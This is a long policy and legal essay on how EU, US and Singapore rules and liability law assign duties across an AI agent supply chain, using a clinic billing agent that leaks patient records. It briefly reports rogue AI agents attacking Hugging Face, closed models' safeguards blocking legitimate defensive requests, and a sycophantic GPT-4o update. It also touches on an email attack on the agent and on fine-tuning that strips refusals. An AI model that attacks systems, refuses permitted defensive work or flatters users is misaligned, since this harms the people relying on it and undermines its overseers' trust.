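The malicious email is plainly a security problem, but the accidental leak involved no attack and may fall outside CoSAI's scheme. CoSAI works only on security and lists safety and consumer privacy as out of scope. The scheme also sets no penalties and leaves remedies to contracts and the law.

Both schemes come mainly from sellers. CoSAI's contributors and reviewers include people from Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. Some list no employer, and none lists a hospital or a patients' group. BSA's members sell software, so they are more often in E's position than in F's. BSA's paper assigns much of the work after the sale to the customer.

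Some of that is reasonable, because F is the party that sees the agent at work. But BSA's principle that companies shouldn't have duties for things outside their control should apply to F as much as to BSA's members, for example when E's approval screen hides an address.

### Limits of recall

Suppose D hears about the missing address, fixes the tool that evening and publishes a new version, which the registry lists. Nothing changes at clinic F, because E pinned the old version and D doesn't know that E exists. The registry can't update E's product either. Other people may also have made forks, separate copies of the code that they develop themselves. OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks on GitHub by late August 2026, and its maintainers can't make the owners of those forks accept a fix.

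Model weights have the same problem. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users because it ran the model itself. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse, although determined people can find copies elsewhere.

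*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes for control. Developers can embed a fingerprint in the weights to help trace modified versions, or monitor the versions that others host publicly. Either method might help A find B's model, but not switch it off.

The same lack of central control has benefits. If C quits or adds something harmful, anyone can continue from the last good version. Outside researchers can examine open components without permission, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model let them do safety research on a system close to the frontier. RedMonk reports that when rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first tried to get help from leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. A single supplier able to withdraw a dangerous model everywhere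 could also withdraw one that people need.

Permission to inspect a component doesn't mean anyone will, and most skills on ClawHub had no stars or comments. Forks also make later repairs harder, because each owner has to apply the fix separately.

How much the lack of a recall matters depends on who holds the copy. E wants its agent to be safe, so it would replace D's tool once it heard about the fault, and F could switch the agent off in the meantime. But someone who downloaded A's model to misuse it would keep the dangerous version.

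## Which party regulation makes responsible before harm occurs

A legislature can order B, C or D to test, document or repair their work, and fine them if they don't, even though Company E has no contract with any of them. It has to choose whom to order before anyone knows which part will fail.

The European Union has written the most detailed rules on who is responsible for safety before harm occurs. Its AI Act assigns duties along the whole supply chain, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software sold in Europe. American states and Singapore have written narrower rules. The EU's Product Liability Directive and California's AB 316 instead address who pays after harm occurs.

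### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system in its work. E is therefore the provider of the billing agent, and clinic F is its deployer. A is also a provider, but of a model, for which the Act has separate rules.

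E and F's duties depend on the agent's purpose. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*). A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and put it through a formal check before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep logs.

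E's agent is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about bills isn't on the list, although deciding who qualifies for publicly funded healthcare is. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as covering agents that coordinate linked actions, but only if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

That leaves E with much lighter duties, none of which would have stopped the leak. It has to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI, and mark the agent's text as machine-generated. E and F also share a duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened it by adding that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

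The same regulation, which amends the AI Act, also postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates are now:

- **2 August 2025:** Duties began for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
- **2 August 2026:** Most other rules began, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.
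- **2 December 2026:** Systems on sale before August 2026 had to start marking the content they generate.
- **2 December 2027:** The high-risk rules begin for the uses listed in Annex III. They had been due in August 2026.
- **2 August 2028:** The high-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

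A company that lawfully sells even one copy of a high-risk system before the new rules apply to it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. It loses this exemption if it changes the design significantly, so it has a reason to leave the design alone. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### When someone downstream becomes the provider

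Article 25 of the Act stops companies from avoiding a provider's duties by operating further down the supply chain. A deployer takes on those duties if it sells someone else's high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

Suppose F's staff find that the billing agent is good at reading patients' emails, and start using it to decide which emergencies a doctor should see first. This new use turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, which makes F its provider. Once the rules apply, F, a small clinic, would have to do the risk management, testing and documentation for software it did not write.

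E would stop being the provider of that system but would have to help F. Under the 2026 amendments, E has to give F enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell F about known limitations and ways the agent fails, and give F access for testing. E has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the manual is enough, so most careful sellers will probably include it. That sentence might also discourage clinics from misusing the agent, but a clinic that did so anyway would get no help from the seller.

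Substantial modification is harder to recognise. The Act defines it as a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Agents change all the time. E may replace B's model with a newer version, D may rewrite a tool's description, and someone at F may add a skill. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain in mid-2026. Until the guidelines are finished, E can protect itself by listing the changes it expects and testing for them in advance.

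### What suppliers must put in writing

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies that require such an agreement. They also made breaches punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

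Anyone who offers tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the agreement requirement. If E sold a high-risk product, C and D would not have to sign an agreement with it. E would still have to meet all its own duties, so it would have to study C's framework and D's tool itself or choose suppliers who were willing to sign.

The exception does not cover general-purpose models. A would therefore need a written agreement with E, though A does not know that E exists and could have thousands of other users like E. The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary template contract terms, and a standard form that users accept before downloading might work. B's position depends on whether its billing model still counts as general-purpose, and the Act gives no clear test for that.

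Written agreements also suit suppliers that a company chooses in advance better than services that an agent finds while it is running. When E's agent sends a question to an insurer's agent, protocols can confirm that the insurer's agent exists and has technical permission to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for that agent, and calls for a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. Nobody would need the registry to trace E's own agent, but it could help where agents from several organisations interact.

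### General-purpose models and open release

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model for the authorities, including how they trained and tested it, and to give companies that build on it the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

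A provider that releases its model openly is exempt from the first two duties and doesn't need a representative. The European Commission (2025) gave its interpretation of the conditions in guidelines for model providers. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model have to be public, and the provider can't charge for the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies to get special permission once they have more than a set number of users.

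A could probably still forbid medical use that lacks human review. The guidelines allow narrow safety terms that are proportionate to a serious risk, although an earlier passage recommends that a licence contain no restrictions beyond credit and sharing terms.

Open models are only partly transparent, though their transparency is the basis for the exemption. E can download A's weights but can't learn from them which tests A ran or what went wrong in them. A would have recorded this in the exempted documents. The guidelines still require public information on the model's capabilities and limitations, which gives E some of what is missing. According to the guidelines, an open release may also reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

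No exemption applies to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

Publishing through a registry does not shift these duties, because under the guidelines a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. A could shift them by releasing the model outside the EU and clearly excluding its use within the EU. If E then sold a product in the EU that contained the model, E would become the model's provider as well as the system's.

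### The one-third threshold

B changed A's model, but the Act does not say when such a change makes someone the provider of a new model. According to the Commission, the change must make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

A common estimate of training compute is

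C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the individual numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. If A's model has 8 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens, then

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

This is above 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, and well below the level for systemic risk. The threshold for B is a third of it, or 2.4 × 10²³. If B fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of billing data, B uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Since the size of the model stays the same, the test in effect compares the amount of text B uses with the amount used to train the original model. B would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

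If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For A's model, that lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. Someone who trained on a trillion tokens would therefore be a provider only if A had kept its compute figures secret.

Even a party that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

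The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It set the bar high so that most people who adapt models don't face a model developer's paperwork. That makes sense for copyright policies and training summaries, but it works badly for safety because compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. With a tiny fraction of the threshold compute, B can weaken the refusals that A trained into the model, and may do so by accident.

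The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines that set this test are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so B can reasonably expect the Commission not to act against it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act bases its duties on the product instead of the model. It covers commercially supplied hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The manufacturer must design the product securely, keep a list of its main software components, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Under the Act as adopted, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities started in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027.

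E is the manufacturer if it sells the agent as software that F installs. If F only uses the agent through a website, the Act may not apply, because it covers online services mainly when a product depends on them to work.

A manufacturer like E must exercise "due diligence" over every component from outside, including free ones whose makers have no commercial interest in them. E might check how regularly C publishes security fixes, look for D's tool in vulnerability databases, and run its own tests. If E finds a vulnerability in D's tool, it has to tell D and deal with the problem in its own product. If E writes a fix, it also has to share the code with D, a form of help to volunteers that few other rules require.

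D has no duties, because publishing free software without trying to make money from it isn't a commercial activity under the Act. The Act also creates a middle category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. A foundation that houses a widely used agent protocol could well be one. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, as far as they are involved. Authorities can't fine them for failing to do so. C would be a steward if it were such a foundation or company, but not if it were one person.

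Registries are also largely outside the rules. Simply hosting other people's software doesn't make a registry its manufacturer or distributor, so the Act would not have required ClawHub to screen the skills that attackers uploaded.

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act overlap for high-risk AI. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amendments repeat it in the AI Act.

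### Both laws applied to the billing agent

| Party | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, base model | Copyright policy and training summary | Unclear for weights alone; probably nothing if A makes no money from the release |
| B, fine-tuning | Nothing, because B is far below the threshold | As for A |
| C, framework | Probably nothing | Light duties if C is a steward, otherwise nothing |
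| D, email tool | Nothing | Nothing |
| E, billing agent | Tells patients that it is an AI, marks its text and supports staff training; far more if high-risk | Full duties if E sells installable software |
| F, clinic | Supports staff training; oversight and logs if high-risk | Nothing |

The table assumes that A's model meets the conditions for open release. Data protection law applies in addition to both Acts. It requires F to keep patients' data secure, and E too when it handles records for F, so someone is responsible for the leak itself. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product, E's duties under that Act also cover the malicious email, because the email is an attack on the product's security.

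No rule requires anyone to check whether the refusals and caution that A trained into the model survived B's fine-tuning, so nobody is responsible for that risk. B is below the threshold, A can't know about B, and E's agent isn't high-risk. The altered model may give patients confident but wrong advice about what they owe without any security flaw or data breach, and neither Act would have required anyone to test for such advice. D also doesn't have to warn anyone that the tool drops the sender's address, so E has to find that out for itself.

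Supervision is also split when different companies make the model and the system. The amendments give the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. E's agent combines parts made by others, so a national authority would supervise E and the AI Office would supervise A. The two authorities would have to cooperate on any failure that arose between A and E.

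### The United States and Singapore

American states mostly regulate one end of the chain or the other. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, also covers the largest developers.

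Other state laws address the organisation that uses AI. Illinois forbids employers to use it in ways that discriminate. California requires clinics to add a notice when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, but the law excludes billing, so F's agent would be exempt. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, which covers several parties but largely leaves out carelessness.

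Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have divided duties more like the AI Act does. Developers were to give deployers documentation, deployers were to assess the system's effects, and anyone who substantially modified a system would count as a developer. Lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

Federal proposals have also tended to target large developers. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require those developers to submit advanced systems to government testing before release. By contrast, a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

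For clinic F, the older federal health privacy law, HIPAA, matters more than any of these. It binds clinics and the companies that handle patient records for them, so an American E would need a contract with F that commits it to protecting the records. D has no duties under HIPAA while the tool runs on E's machines, but if D ran the server and patients' emails passed through it, D would probably fall under HIPAA as well. Basing the duty on who handles patient data is a more precise way to reach a small supplier than imposing a general duty on everyone who publishes code.

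Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is the only one of these documents written specifically for agents. It is voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it, and is aimed mainly at organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and data before switching it on, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the whole system, and tell users what the agent can do. It also recommends settling responsibilities with outside suppliers. E and F would probably have prevented the leak if they had followed it.

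| Rule | Model developer | Parties between | Organisation using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with exemptions for open models | Yes, mostly if high-risk | Yes, mostly if high-risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only as a manufacturer or steward | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | The largest only | No | No |
| Illinois employment law | No | No | Employers |
| HIPAA | Only if it handles patient records | If they handle patient records | Clinics and insurers |
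| Singapore's framework | Little | Advice | Advice |

### Where the duties should fall

The argument for placing duties on developers is that they have the money and technical knowledge, and that one repair to a model can improve every product later built on it. The argument for placing duties on users is that only the user knows what the system is for. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) accept the premises of both arguments.

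Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on one party makes that party answer for things it cannot know about or control. They would keep the regulated user as the main responsible party and give others duties that match their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research and has an interest in leaving the main responsibility with users, because it sells models and cloud services. However, the analysis of what each party knows agrees with earlier work on supply chains.

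E was the party best placed to prevent the leak, because A could not have restored the address that D's tool left out and F had no way of knowing it was missing. The leak therefore supports neither simple position. The usual objection to putting duties on firms like E is that they are small. Their size is a better reason to make suppliers tell them more, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, than to excuse them from testing what they sell to hospitals.

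Open-source groups fear that duties on publishers would drive volunteers away. In April 2023, organisations including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative warned that the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act would have a chilling effect on free software. Their concern was reasonable, since most maintainers are unpaid and can stop whenever they like. Legislators responded by exempting non-commercial work and creating the legal category of open-source steward, so it is unknown how many projects would have closed under the first draft.

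The best reply to these groups is that E's patients face the same risk whether or not D was paid. The Cyber Resilience Act moves the safety work to the company that profits from the component and requires nothing of D. The AI Act does the same for C's framework and D's tool, but only when the product is high-risk.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend, because A may be a large company and could publish the test results it already has with little effort. B could also publish a short note on what it changed and whether it repeated A's safety tests. Requiring these disclosures from organisations that release models commercially, but not from hobbyists, would fill much of the gap around B's fine-tuning without making A or B responsible for clinic F.

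## How courts and liability rules divide the loss after harm

If a regulator fines company E over the billing agent, the patients whose records reached a stranger get none of the money. To get compensation, they usually have to bring a claim. The result depends on the kind of harm they suffered, what they can prove and whether they can find the people responsible.

### The steps of a claim

Legal systems differ in detail, but a claim usually goes through these steps:

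1. **Harm.** The claimants show that they suffered a kind of loss that the rule covers.
2. **Fault or defect.** In a negligence claim, they show that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability for products, they show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker then has to pay even if it was careful.
3. **Causation.** They show that the carelessness or the defect led to the harm.
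4. **Defendants.** They choose whom to sue from among the parties that the rule covers. A party can help cause a leak and still fall outside the rule.
5. **Defences.** The defendants can argue, for example, that the claimants were careless themselves.
6. **Division.** If several parties are liable, the court decides how much the claimants can collect from each.
7. **Recourse.** A party that has paid more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others.

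Whether liability depends on fault or on defect matters a great deal for assembled systems. If E tested its agent as carefully as any competitor, it was probably not negligent. A court could still find the agent defective, because a billing agent that sends out medical records without checking who is asking is less safe than patients are entitled to expect. The court would judge the product as a whole, so showing that the model, the framework and the email tool all met their specifications would not help E.

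### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists and lawyers have a standard test for who should bear a loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

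Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a leak that would cost 100,000, so the expected loss is 10,000 a year. D could spend 200 to make the email tool return the full address. E could spend 1,000 to change its own copy of the tool. Clinic F could pay a clerk 25,000 to check every reply. If F bears the loss, it won't hire the clerk, because the clerk costs more than the expected loss. It will put up with the leaks unless it can persuade E or D to fix the tool.

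D's repair is the cheapest, but D doesn't know that a clinic uses the tool, and finding out what every user does with it would cost far more than 200. To deal with this problem, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked instead, in 1972, who is best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the answer. Here that is E, which knows what the agent handles and can either change the tool or pay D to do it.

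Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also starts from the rules that would bring the greatest economic and social benefit, and argues that AI upsets traditional thinking less than people assume. The clinic example supports that view because it applies an ordinary comparison of precautions to a new technology. The test is less helpful when several parties must each act, as the models of team incentives showed.

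### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which nearly amounts to choosing E in advance. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

Older products stay under the 1985 law unless they are substantially modified. According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), such a modification creates a new product, even if it arrives as a software update. An agent that E sold in 2025 could therefore come under the 2024 directive after a major rebuild.

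The Directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it. E therefore can't avoid the Directive by running the agent on its own servers, although doing so might take the agent outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

#### Which harms count

The leak at clinic F is not by itself a harm that the Directive covers. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. The recitals distinguish leaked data from corrupted data and exclude claims based only on loss of privacy, financial loss or discrimination. The clinic can't claim for its own losses either, because the Directive protects only natural persons.

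For the leak itself, patients could claim compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation from F and, in some cases, from E, which handles the records for F. If both are responsible, either may have to pay the full amount and could then recover part of it from the other. D would owe nothing under that law unless patients' emails passed through D's own server.

The Directive would apply if a patient developed a medically recognised depression after the stranger spread the contents of the record. Suppose that happens.

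#### Who has to pay

E is liable as the maker of the product, including for any defective component that it built in or agreed to. The maker of a defective component is liable too, but the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If C and D publish as volunteers, the patient can't use the Directive against them, and E has to pay for harm caused by defects in their code as if it had written the code.

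A is in a weaker position than D. Giving something away can still be a commercial activity, and A may publish its model to win customers for other services. The recitals also describe free software as software whose source code is openly shared, but weights aren't source code, and A's licence may restrict how people use them. A court could therefore treat A as a commercial component maker, although the patient would still have to show that the model was defective.

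B could count as the manufacturer of a new product if it changed A's model substantially and supplied the result commercially. B could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product its changes didn't affect. That would be hard, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour throughout a model.

If D sold the tool commercially, D would have a good defence, because a component maker isn't liable when the defect comes from the design of the finished product. D's tool worked as documented, and E connected it to patient records. But D might still lose if a court decided that an email tool without addresses is defective in its own right.

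E couldn't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming D or the stranger. Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness, which covers the malicious email. A warning in E's manual wouldn't be enough to reduce this liability, and no contract term can limit it. Only the injured person's carelessness can lower the amount.

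If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU, the patient can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor can become liable if it does neither within a month. A registry that offers free downloads would probably not count as a distributor, since the Directive covers commercial supply.

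#### What the patient has to prove

The patient has to prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order E to hand over relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if E refuses to comply, if E broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

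In very complex cases, if the patient would face excessive difficulty even with E's evidence, it is enough to show that a defect, or its connection to the harm, was likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to benefit from this rule. E can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although this defence is very unlikely to excuse a missing email address.

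These rules help the patient most with claims about the finished product. To add A or B as a defendant, the patient must still link a defect in the model to the harm, and B may have kept few records of what its fine-tuning changed.

#### How far member states have got

A directive generally binds companies only once a country has written it into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only ones of the 27 member states to have finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only first steps, and the law firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

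In a country that misses the deadline, a patient may have to rely on the old national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The new laws will also differ between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will still not let manufacturers use the defence that nobody could have known about a defect, and that Finland and Sweden propose wording that could make the rule for complex cases easier to use. It isn't clear whether that wording is legal, since countries generally can't be stricter or more lenient than the Directive.

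The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. For now, claims outside the Product Liability Directive and data protection law depend on each country's own rules.

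### Dividing a loss when one party is missing

Suppose a court outside the EU values the patients' loss at 100,000 and finds E 50% at fault, D 30% and B 20%. D published the tool under a username and has since deleted the account. Nobody can trace D.

If each party pays only its own share, the patients collect 50,000 from E and 20,000 from B but do not recover the remaining 30,000.

Under joint and several liability, the injured person may recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. The patients can therefore collect all 100,000 from E, which then has to seek reimbursement from B and D. If E recovers 20,000 from B and nothing from D, it pays 80,000. Some legal systems instead divide an unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. E would then bear 50/70 of the loss, about 71,400, and B 20/70, about 28,600.

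California has a mixed rule for personal injuries. Since voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, parties at fault have been jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as distress. If 40,000 of the patients' loss is economic and 60,000 is for distress, the only part they can't recover is D's 30% share of the 60,000, or 18,000.

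| Rule | Patients recover | E finally pays | B finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | 70,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, E absorbs D's share | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, D's share spread over E and B | 100,000 | 71,400 | 28,600 |
| California's mixed rule, E absorbs D's economic share | 82,000 | 62,000 | 20,000 |

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a party with a small share of the fault. If E went bankrupt with only 40,000 left for the patients, they could collect the remaining 60,000 from B, which was only 20% at fault and had never heard of D. Limiting B's liability to 20,000 would avoid this, but the patients would then bear 40,000 of a loss that was not their fault.

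I think the case for making E cover D's share is much better than the case for making B cover it.

B had no say in which tool E chose, and E could have picked a traceable supplier or bought insurance.

The EU's Directive reaches much the same result through different rules. If D is a volunteer, D has no share of the liability, so E owes an injured patient the full amount and has no claim against D under the Directive. If D sold the tool through a small business, D and E would be jointly and severally liable for a defect in it. D could ask E to agree in advance not to seek recourse, though the patient could still sue D. The Directive allows such agreements for small software makers, on the reasoning that the maker of the finished product is liable in any case.

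### Negligence, components and AB 316 in the United States

American claimants will often have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. American courts also disagree about whether software is a "product".

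E may have been careless in how it chose its parts. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm FKKS expects courts to consider whether a company took reasonable care in selecting an AI vendor. It also expects claims that vendors failed to warn their customers about known limits. E could have found the missing address with one test email, so a negligence claim against it looks strong even without a defect rule.

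The component-parts doctrine protects many suppliers further up the chain. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a component seller is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective. A company that sells a valve with no defect doesn't have to study every machine that contains one.

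Under this doctrine, D would probably owe nothing, even as a commercial seller, if the tool worked as documented and D had no part in E's design. The same would be true of B if it only uploaded a general billing model. But if B's engineers had worked with E to tune the model for answering patients' emails, B could be liable for the result because it had helped with the integration. The doctrine therefore gives suppliers some reason to stay out of their customers' designs, even though a conversation between D and E would have revealed the missing address.

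Comparative fault, the method behind the percentages in the worked example, lets a court divide responsibility among everyone who was careless. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. According to *AB 316*, the California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, lawmakers amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. So E can't argue that the agent decided on its own to send the records, but it can argue that D's tool hid the address or that F ignored its instructions.

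AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't already, and it has no rule for dividing the loss. It also may not cover every party in the chain. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A's model and E's agent clearly fit that definition, but D's tool only fetches email, so D might still be able to argue that the model, not the tool, sent the records.

Courts have started rejecting the argument that an AI system acted alone. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it would human staff.

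That rule works well for patients, because they know who F is. It does much less to settle how F, E and the suppliers divide the loss. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 American ruling that reached further up the supply chain. It let a job applicant pursue a claim against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. But the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, and Workday, unlike D, was a commercial vendor with employers as customers.

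### When agents choose other agents

So far, E has chosen every part. Suppose instead that E's agent receives a question about insurance, finds an insurer's agent and passes it the question. The insurer's agent then calls a translation agent from a third company, and at some point a patient's record reaches a stranger. No person at E, F or the insurer chose that combination of agents.

Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that existing law is poorly suited to dividing losses when many parties assemble an AI system. The component-parts doctrine assumes that somebody selected the parts in advance, employer-style liability assumes that somebody authorised the work, and rules for several wrongdoers assume that a court can tell what each contributed. AB 316 doesn't settle which of several companies is barred from blaming the AI.

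The first objection is partly right, because it is odd to call E the assembler of a product that includes a translation agent E has never heard of. But E decided to let its agent pick partners, and what limits to place on it. A claimant can argue that an agent that hands medical records to unknown services is badly designed, whichever service it chooses. E made that design decision before the agent ran, so the claim doesn't depend on treating the translation agent as a component.

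European law has a similar uncertainty. The Directive makes E liable for components that E authorised or consented to, but under its recitals, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. If a clerk at F installs a skill, E may well escape liability for defects in that skill. If E's own agent makes the connection, a court would have to decide whether the agent's choice counts as E's consent. Even if it doesn't, E could be liable for the agent's own design, because the Directive takes into account the foreseeable effects of other products on the agent.

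Srinivasan's objection about authority is weaker. An employer can be liable for an act it didn't authorise if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. If courts extended that rule to AI, passing on an insurance question would probably fall within the billing agent's job. AB 316's wording covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so none of the three companies could use the autonomy defence. They could still blame one another, and the law contains no guidance on who should win that argument.

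Arguing that the harm was unpredictable may not help E much either. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. E couldn't have foreseen the translation agent, but it could have foreseen that an agent free to share records would sometimes share them with the wrong party.

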